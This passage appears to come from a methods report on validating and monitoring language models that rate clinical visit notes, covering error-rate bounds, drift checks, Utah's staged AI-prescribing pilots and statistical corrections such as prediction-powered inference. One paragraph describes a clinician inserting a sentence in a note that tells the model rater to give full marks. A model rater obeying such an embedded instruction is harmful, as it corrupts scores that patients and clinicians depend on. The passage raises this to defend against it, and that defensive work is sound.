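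The number of serious errors in the test limits what a perfect result can prove. If the model's true miss rate is *q*, the chance that it catches all *n* errors is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

A model that misses 1% of serious errors has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching all 300 in a test. A model that catches all 300 could therefore still have a true miss rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. With 30 errors, that limit rises to about 10%. When a model catches every error, the limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*, the number of errors tested.

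| Serious errors in the test | Missed by the model | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

Small samples make published results less certain. The South African jury of models missed 4.2% of dangerous diagnoses, which works out to 4 of 95, so the true rate could be about 9%.

These limits hold only for errors like the ones in the test. Testing a model on 300 copies of the same wrong dose gives an amount of evidence closer to that of one test than of 300. How a study scores missing answers also matters. When a model failed to return a usable score, Buckley and colleagues assigned the score farthest from the physicians', so that a model could not improve its results by failing on hard cases.

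If serious errors occur in 2% of visits, finding 300 of them would require a random sample of about 15,000 visits. Reviewing each visit once, at five minutes per visit, would take 1,250 hours. Most health systems will therefore have to rely on the extra cases and on planted errors.

### Subgroups, planted errors and evidence from outside the note

Good overall results can hide failure in one clinic, language, patient group or style of note. A sample of 400 visits spread evenly over Penda's 16 clinics has only 25 from each. If half of those contain a treatment error, the estimate of the model's sensitivity in each clinic is based on about a dozen errors and has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. It is better to sample extra visits from a few groups, chosen in advance, where the model is most likely to make mistakes, such as infants, notes in a mixture of languages, or very short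 notes.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues also recommend changing only a patient's demographic details and checking whether the score moves. The test should use cases in which the change makes no clinical difference, because age and sex often affect the right treatment. They would accept a correlation of up to 0.2 between score and word count on notes of controlled quality. In ordinary notes, more thorough care could legitimately produce a higher correlation.

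To plant errors, physicians take notes the panel rated as sound and change or remove one fact in each. They should choose mistakes that matter in their own clinics, such as an adult dose for a child or a missing referral. Omissions need a separate pass mark because model raters have caught far fewer omissions than false statements.

A random subset of visits should also have a recording, a second examination or independent test results, to reveal omissions that the note does not show. If physicians with that evidence find a treatment error in 10 of 100 visits that the model had rated as sound, the true share among all visits with that rating is probably between 5% and 18%. A health system that skips this step can still report how physicians would rate its notes, but it should not call the result an error rate for care.

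The rater should also come from a different developer than any model that advises the clinicians, because models from the same developer may make the same mistakes. This may be a bigger concern than favouritism. In the South African study, models scored diagnoses from their own developer at most 0.041 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could be chance. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in three leading models on four tasks, but neither result rules out shared mistakes.

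Using a model from a different developer reduces the risk of shared errors but doesn't eliminate it. Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. They also calculate that a majority vote of three raters, each wrong on 15% of cases, would be wrong on 6% if their errors were independent but on 11% if the errors had a correlation of 0.6.

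### Freeze the rater and keep checking it

Once a rater passes, the health system should freeze the model version, the prompt, the settings and the software that feeds notes to the model. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that developers often update commercial models without notice. An open model on the health system's own hardware avoids this problem. PrecepTron, for example, runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

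A model's ratings vary between runs even when its version is fixed. Rouillard and colleagues had each of their models score the same three diagnoses 30 times. On a five-point scale, the average standard deviation was 0.10 for o3's safety scores and 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the list of alternative diagnoses. Repeating the ratings on part of the validation sample shows how large a change in scores must be to exceed this variation.

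A health system should first run the model rater silently. In their review of 134 studies, Li and colleagues suggest running such a rater on real cases without showing anyone the results or letting them affect care. Physicians keep reviewing notes as before, and the health system learns how well the rater handles notes as they arrive, including blank fields, duplicates and failed transfers.

Such a fault occurred in Nairobi, where the field for the patient's main complaint went missing from visits after 9 April 2025, and Korom and colleagues left the later history scores out of their analysis. If no one had been monitoring the model's ratings, they might have falsely shown a sudden, sharp drop in the quality of history-taking at every clinic.

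For as long as the model is in use, it should re-rate a fixed set of notes with known answers at regular intervals. Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose an alert if results move more than 5% from the original level. Because the notes never change, any shift beyond the usual variation must come from the model or its software. A second kind of check is also needed, because a fixed set cannot detect changes in how clinicians write, for example when an adviser starts prompting them.

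The other check is a random audit, in which physicians rate current visits without seeing the model's scores. The health system should decide in advance what audit result would return it to physician review. Suppose the model disagreed with the physician panel on 13% of visits during validation. Each month the panel rates 100 random visits, and the health system returns to physician review if the model disagrees on more than 20. If the true disagreement rate stayed at 13%, the model would still exceed this limit by chance in about 2% of months, or nearly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm each year. If the rate rose to 25%, a single month's audit would have an 85% chance of detecting it.

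A hundred visits will usually contain only a couple of serious errors, so this audit provides little evidence about how often the model misses them. To look for those misses, staff can have the model rate the visit behind every new incident report and investigate each visit it rates as sound. Li, Akhtar and colleagues would also start a formal review if people override more than 15% of the model's ratings. A low override rate is only weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because busy reviewers may accept whatever score is on the screen.

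The health system has to repeat the validation for any new model or prompt, partly on visits not used to tune it. For about a month, the old and new versions should both rate the same visits, to separate the effect of the update from changes in the clinics. The health system also has to keep enough trained reviewers on call to resume physician review if its rules require it.

### What each use demands

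No published standard sets pass marks for these uses. The ones below follow from what would go wrong in each case.

| Use | What the model must get right | Suggested pass mark | What physicians still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic-wide trends | Harshness stays the same over time and between clinics | Any shift is smaller than the change managers would act on | Audit random visits every month |
| Research outcomes | Errors are as easy to detect in one study group as in the other | Any difference between groups is too small to explain the result | Rate random visits from every group |
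| Feedback to clinicians | Most flagged errors are real | Panel confirms at least 80% of flags | Check serious flags and answer disputes |
| Decisions about a job | Ratings are fair to this particular clinician | None: the model may not decide | Read a random set of the clinician's visits |
| Clearance of AI-delivered care | Serious misses are very rare | Miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence | Approve every case at first, then audit |

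Model ratings are easiest to validate for tracking trends, because a constant bias cancels out when a clinic compares this month with last. But showing that the bias is constant requires visits rated by both the model and the physician panel. If the two disagree on 13% of visits, about equally in both directions, measuring the bias in one clinic to within five percentage points takes about 200 such visits.

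Unlike managers, researchers can wait until a study ends and rate all the notes together, in random order, with one frozen model. This removes drift, but one group's notes may still be easier to rate, so the panel has to check the model in each group.

False alarms are the difficulty in using model ratings for feedback to clinicians. Suppose a model is right about 87% of visits with an error and 87% of visits without one. If half of all visits contain an error, 87% of the model's flags are correct. If only 10% do, 43% of its flags are correct, and clinicians will soon learn to ignore them. Feedback on rare errors therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than feedback on common ones.

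When ratings inform decisions about a clinician's job, rating more visits does not correct for a model that makes more mistakes on one clinician's notes than on another's. Suppose two clinicians each have 400 rated visits and made errors in 30% of them. The model catches 85% of the errors for both, but it wrongly flags 10% of the first clinician's sound visits and 20% of the second's, because the second writes very short notes. Their rated error rates are then 32.5% and 39.5%. Chance moves each figure by only two or three points, so the second clinician looks clearly worse because of note length, even though both made errors equally often.

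Clinicians also have more reason to manipulate the ratings when the stakes are high. Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite attacks on general-purpose model raters that succeeded more than 90% of the time, and a clinician could add a sentence to a note telling the model to give full marks. In high-stakes cases, a model's score should at most prompt a physician review. Several physicians should then review a random set of the clinician's visits, mixed with colleagues' visits, without seeing the model's scores. The clinician should be able to respond to their findings.

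Clearing AI-delivered care is the most demanding use of model ratings, because there may be no clinician to catch a mistake that both the treating model and the rating model make. Model ratings can provide additional warnings, but physicians should decide whether to clear the care.

### Staged oversight in Utah

A one-year pilot in Utah lets software from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Physician oversight loosens over three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

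Under Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes some rules for a company without endorsing its software. The company may not disclaim liability for harm, and auditors the office has vetted may receive data for statistical validation.

Oversight is greatest in the first stage, when least is known, but that stage covers only 100 patients. If one prescription in 100 were dangerous, there would be a 37% chance that none of those patients got one. By the 500th patient, the chance that no one has received a dangerous prescription falls below 1%, but from the 101st patient on, a physician may find the mistake only after the patient has used the drug.

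Utah set pass marks for a pilot in which Legion's software renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy and must agree with more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they reach the pharmacy and must agree with more than 99%. After that, physicians check random samples every month. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the same two review stages, of 250 and 1,000 patients, for Doctronic, which renews a wider range of drugs.

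Legion's first stage allows four disagreements between the software and physicians in 250 requests. If physicians would disagree with the software on 3% of requests, it would still have about a 13% chance of passing by luck, so the second stage is needed. That stage allows nine disagreements in 1,000, but an agreement rate alone does not show whether those are harmless differences or dangerous renewals. Agreement will also tend to be higher if physicians see the software's decision before making their own.

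In all of these pilots, software provides the care and physicians judge it, so the results cannot show whether a model could do the judging. A health system could still borrow the design by having physicians rate every visit alongside the model at first, then a large share of visits, then a random sample, with a pass mark at each stage.

### Clinics where nobody reviews notes

Much of this protocol assumes that physicians already review notes, but in most clinics they read very few or none. In those clinics, even a mediocre model can help choose which notes physicians read. For example, a network might have 1,000 visits a day, 20 of them with a serious error, and enough physician time to read 20 notes. A random 20 would include 0.4 visits with a serious error on average. If a model flagged half of the visits with serious errors and 10% of the others, it would flag 108 notes, and a random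 20 of those would include an average of 1.9 visits with a serious error, nearly five times as many.

There is some evidence that model ratings can help identify diagnoses that specialists would dispute. In South Africa, the specialist panels were more likely to disagree with a ward's diagnosis when the model jury's ratings showed a bigger safety gap between that diagnosis and AI diagnoses of the same case.

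The argument against using model ratings is that they can create unwarranted confidence. In the same network, ten serious errors a day would go unflagged, and a manager who sees mostly good ratings may decide that physician review is unnecessary. Clinicians may start to write notes to score well. Clinics without reviewers also tend to lack the physicians to validate a rater, and they often differ greatly from the settings best represented in models' training data. Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out that these data lean towards English-language records from Western academic hospitals.

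The case for using model ratings to triage notes is stronger than the case for using them to measure error rates. When a model only chooses which notes a physician reads next, each false alarm takes a few minutes of the physician's time, and most of the errors it misses are in notes that nobody would have read anyway. When it produces an error rate for a clinic or a clinician, nobody checks the individual ratings, and the rate may be wrong by an unknown amount. A network whose physicians can read 20 notes a day could assign them 15 flagged notes and five drawn at random. After three months, the random sample would cover about 450 visits, enough to begin a proper validation.

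## Estimating error rates from many model ratings and a few physician ratings

A health system can estimate its error rate by having the model rate every visit and physicians rate a random validation sample of a few hundred. It then uses the visits with both ratings to correct the error rate calculated from the model's ratings. The corrected rate estimates how often physicians would mark an error, so it still includes any mistakes that physicians and the model share.

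Having the model rate more visits does not remove its bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a rater with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. For most of the true rates they tested, the 95% interval around the rater's uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate.

### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

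The visits that a model flags are the errors it catches plus the sound visits it wrongly flags:

flagged share = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model flags 30% of visits, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected error rate is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1), or about 23%. At that rate, 1,000 visits would include about 231 with errors and 769 without. The model would flag about 185 of the first group and 115 of the second, for a total of 300, which matches the 30% flagged.

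Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, note that researchers have used corrections of this kind to estimate the prevalence of Covid-19 and causes of death.

Whether a model overstates or understates the error rate depends on the true rate. The model in the example overstates rates below 43% and understates rates above it. The correction can also give impossible answers. If the model flagged only 12% of visits, which is below its false-alarm rate, the formula would return an error rate of −5%. This would be due to either chance or a wrong estimate of specificity.

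The larger problem is the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies the chance errors in the other numbers, and sensitivity and specificity are estimated from only a few physician ratings.

In the example, suppose physicians rate 400 random visits and the model rates an unlimited number. The corrected rate would have a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for the physicians' ratings alone. The health system would therefore get a more precise estimate without the model.

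Even with unlimited model ratings, the correction improves on physician ratings alone only if the correlation between model and physician ratings is above about 0.71. In the example, the correlation is 0.60, which is too low. Lee and colleagues checked seven models against people's preferences between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

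### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the model's rate by the average disagreement in the validation sample:

estimate = model's rate over all visits + average of (physician − model) in the sample

An error counts as 1 and no error as 0. If the model flags errors in 50% of all visits, but in the sample physicians also rated it flags 48% and they flag 40%, the estimated error rate is 50% minus the 8-point difference, or 42%.

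If *N* visits have only a model rating and *n* have both, the variance of the estimate is

variance of model ratings / *N* + variance of (physician − model) / *n*

With thousands of model ratings, the first term almost disappears. What remains depends on how much the differences vary. Physician ratings alone have a variance of

variance of physician ratings / *n*

so the model helps only if the differences vary less than the physicians' ratings do. When physicians and the model mark errors equally often, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it can still be worse than using no model.

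Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the model an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = physicians' rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate over all visits − model's rate in the sample)

In this form, the estimate uses the model's ratings only to check whether the sample happened to contain unusually good or bad visits. If the model flags 40% of the sample but 42% of all visits, the sample was probably a little better than average, and the error rate from the physicians' ratings should be raised by an amount that depends on the weight λ.

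A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the untuned method. If the same random sample supplies the sensitivity and specificity, a weight of 1/J gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate. The weight with the smallest variance is

λ = covariance of physician and model ratings / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of model ratings)

When *N* is much larger than *n* and the model and physicians mark errors equally often, the weight equals the correlation between their ratings, ρ. The variance is then (1 − ρ²) times the variance from physician ratings alone. If the model's ratings are uninformative, their weight is near zero and they do little harm to the estimate.

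Both versions assume that the validation sample is random. If physicians choose to read more visits from some clinics, each difference must be weighted by the number of visits it represents. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions also assume that the sampling plan does not depend on earlier results. An auditor who keeps adding visits from clinics where the model has done badly would need a newer method that allows for this.

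### What the model adds to 500 physician ratings

In Nairobi, Korom and colleagues compared model and physician ratings of treatment errors and found a kappa of 0.346 for GPT-4.1 and 0.338 for o3. Kappa equals the correlation when both raters mark errors equally often, so 0.34 is a realistic value for ρ. Suppose physicians rate 500 random visits, the model rates a very large number, and both mark errors in 40% of the visits they rate.

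The estimates assume that physicians mark 40% of the sample, and that the model flags 40% of the sample but 42% of all visits. The physicians' ratings then have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The differences have a larger variance of 2 × 0.24 × (1 − 0.34) = 0.317. With tuning, the variance is 0.24 × (1 − 0.34²) = 0.212. Dividing each variance by 500 and taking the square root gives the standard errors below.

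| Method | Weight on the model | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of physician ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians only | 0 | 40.0% | 2.2 points | 500 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.94 | 45.9% | 6.1 points | 65 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 1 | 42.0% | 2.5 points | 379 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.34 | 40.7% | 2.1 points | 565 |

The tuned method gains the equivalent of 13% more physician ratings, because 1 / (1 − 0.34²) is 1.13. At five minutes a note, the 65 extra ratings would take a physician about five and a half hours. That saving is small compared with the work of building a model rater for this purpose, but if the model ratings already exist, the health system can get it without that work.

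The same result can help researchers plan how many human ratings to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the number needed falls by a fraction of about ρ², here 12%, so 442 ratings would be as informative as 500. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times its size. That requires a correlation of 0.63, nearly twice the Nairobi correlation.

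Even the 13% is uncertain in small samples, because the analyst has to estimate λ from the same physician ratings. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested the tuned method with 100 to 500 human judgments and a model whose preferences correlated weakly with people's, and found a marginal improvement.

Using the model's full score instead of a yes-or-no flag might improve precision a little more. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no ratings, no method is more precise than the tuned method in large samples without further assumptions. But a score from 1 to 5 gives more information than a flag. The analyst can replace each score with the share of notes at that score in which physicians marked an error, average those shares over all visits, and correct the result with the sample as before.

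### Correcting towards a panel's verdict

The gain is small partly because the model cannot predict the noise in a single physician's ratings. It should predict a panel's verdict better.

The table uses the earlier assumptions for Nairobi that a very large panel would find errors in half of visits and that each physician would agree with the panel 74% of the time.

| Rating to predict | Model's correlation with it | Gain from the tuned method |
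|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0.34 | 13% |
| Majority of three | 0.47 | 29% |
| Majority of five | 0.55 | 43% |
| Very large panel | 0.72 | 108% |

If five physicians read each of 100 visits, adding the model's ratings makes the estimate as precise as if the physicians had read 143 visits without the model. That saves 215 physician readings, compared with 65 when the 500 readings are spread over 500 different visits. But the five-physician estimate is still less precise because it covers far fewer visits. Its standard error is 4.2 points, compared with 2.1 for the 500 visits.

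A panel is useful because single physicians' ratings can give the wrong error rate. Suppose a large panel would find errors in 10% of visits. A physician who matches the panel 74% of the time would mark errors in about 31%, mostly by mistake. Correcting a model towards single physicians' ratings would bring its estimate close to 31%, no matter how many visits they rated. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements, but most physician review doesn't work that way.

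A health system should spread its readings over as many visits as possible to estimate how often a typical reviewer would object. To estimate how often a panel would find an error, it needs several readings per visit, at least in part of the sample.

### Reusing an old validation sample

Although the Rogan–Gladen correction is imprecise, it has an advantage when the error rate changes. Suppose physicians rated a sample in January, when 40% of visits contained an error, and the rate has fallen to 30% by June. The model's sensitivity is still 0.80 and its specificity 0.85, so it flags 41% of visits in January and 34.5% in June.

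With January's sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct rate for June, (0.345 − 0.15) / 0.65 = 30%. Untuned prediction-powered inference subtracts January's average difference of one point between model and physician ratings and gives 33.5%. The tuned version does worse, at 35.8%, because it starts from January's physician rate and moves only part of the way toward the untuned estimate.

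Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When the validation sample had a different true rate from the data they wanted to correct, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

But it does so only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If clinicians start writing longer notes or a new adviser changes what they record, January's figures may no longer apply. A fresh random sample, such as the monthly audit, protects against both kinds of change. At 100 visits a month, though, the audit's standard error is nearly five percentage points, so a health system would have to combine several months to detect a modest trend.

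### A separate correction for each group

Comparing clinicians with and without decision support requires a separate correction in each group, because the model may miss more errors in one group's notes than in the other's. For example, the model's sensitivity could be 0.80 without decision support and 0.65 with it, even if both groups have a true error rate of 40% and the model's specificity is 0.85 in both.

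| | Without decision support | With decision support | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Model's flags | 41% | 35% | 6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, comparison group's figures used for both | 40% | 30.8% | 9.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate figures | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The shared correction makes the false improvement larger because it divides the six-point gap by a J of 0.65. With a J of 0.34, the gap would become almost 18 points. Subtracting the same average difference from both groups' rates, as someone might do in a careless use of prediction-powered inference, would leave the gap at six points.

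This can reverse the direction of a result. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

Separate tuned corrections correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead. The grader did little better than guessing on Gemma's answers (J = 0.09), and no correction can recover much from ratings that poor.

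Checking whether the model is equally accurate in both groups is not a sufficient safeguard. On mathematics questions, Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate and Fiedler found no significant difference in J between them, but the shared correction still produced a significant gap of 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with another. For visit notes with a J of about 0.34, 250 physician ratings in each group would measure the difference in J only to within about 17 percentage points, so the check could easily miss the drop in sensitivity in the example above.

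Correcting each group's error rate separately requires more physician ratings. If 500 ratings are split evenly between two groups, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 4.1 points with the tuned method, twice that of a single overall rate. A study would need roughly 590 physician ratings per group without the model, and 520 with it, to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference, which is about what physicians found for treatment in Nairobi. The groups can share the weight λ, since any fixed weight leaves the estimates unbiased, but each needs its own physician ratings.

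Korom and colleagues report the models' results for Nairobi without correcting them. For treatment errors, the interval around GPT-4.1's relative reduction is less than half as wide as the physicians', because GPT-4.1 rated many visits and the interval reflects only chance variation in those ratings. It does not account for the possibility that the ratings may be wrong more often in one group.

The physicians' intervals imply that they rated about 1,600 visits per group in the main study period. At a correlation of 0.34, separate tuned corrections would narrow the physicians' interval by only about 5%, from 11.5 points wide to about 10.9, and could move its centre in either direction. Anyone with the data could make this calculation without more physician ratings.

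### Estimates for individual clinicians

A validation sample estimates a clinic network's error rate much more precisely than the rate of each clinician in it. Physicians in Nairobi rated 5,666 visits, an average of about 53 for each of the 106 clinicians. If errors occur in 40% of visits, and visits are independent, the whole sample estimates the network's rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. One clinician's 53 ratings estimate that clinician's rate only to within 13 points, or about 12.5 with the tuned method.

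Measuring a clinician's rate to within five percentage points would take about 370 physician ratings. The median clinician had about 400 visits in the study, so physicians would have to review nearly all of them.

A correction based on the network's average sensitivity and specificity costs less but can be unfair. In the earlier example, two clinicians both make errors in 30% of visits, but the model flags 32.5% of one's visits and 39.5% of the other's. Correcting both rates with a sensitivity of 0.85 and an average specificity of 0.85 gives estimated error rates of 25% and 35%, which widens the false gap from seven percentage points to ten.

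Statisticians often handle small samples with shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. Suppose true error rates vary between clinicians with a standard deviation of eight percentage points around a mean of 40%. A clinician whose 53 physician-rated visits show a rate of 55% would get an estimate of about 49%. Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average and helps in deciding whose visits to review next. But it also makes unusually good or bad clinicians look closer to average, so more physician ratings are still needed when someone's job depends on the estimate.

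*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) covers a similar case, in which a model rates many messages from each of many people, and uses one weight for everyone. A review of visits could use the same design, with a common λ and physicians' ratings of each clinician's own visits, but each clinician would still have too few physician ratings.

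### Reporting a corrected rate

Fiedler recommends reporting whether a rate was corrected and by which method, how many human ratings the correction used, and whether the groups shared those ratings. A report should also give the model's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J in each group, with uncertainty intervals. For visit notes, it should also state whether the target was one physician's rating or a panel's verdict.

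The interval has to include uncertainty in the correction as well as in the model's average. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs with known answers. The researchers redrew the 82 papers at random 10,000 times, each time varying the sensitivity and specificity and recalculating the corrected rate. The interval was the middle 95% of the results.

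A health system could do the same by redrawing clinicians instead of papers, keeping each clinician's visits together to account for their similarity. It should also redraw the physician-rated visits. The resulting interval may be wide. When Lee and colleagues corrected GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of how often people preferred each of six chatbots, the intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.
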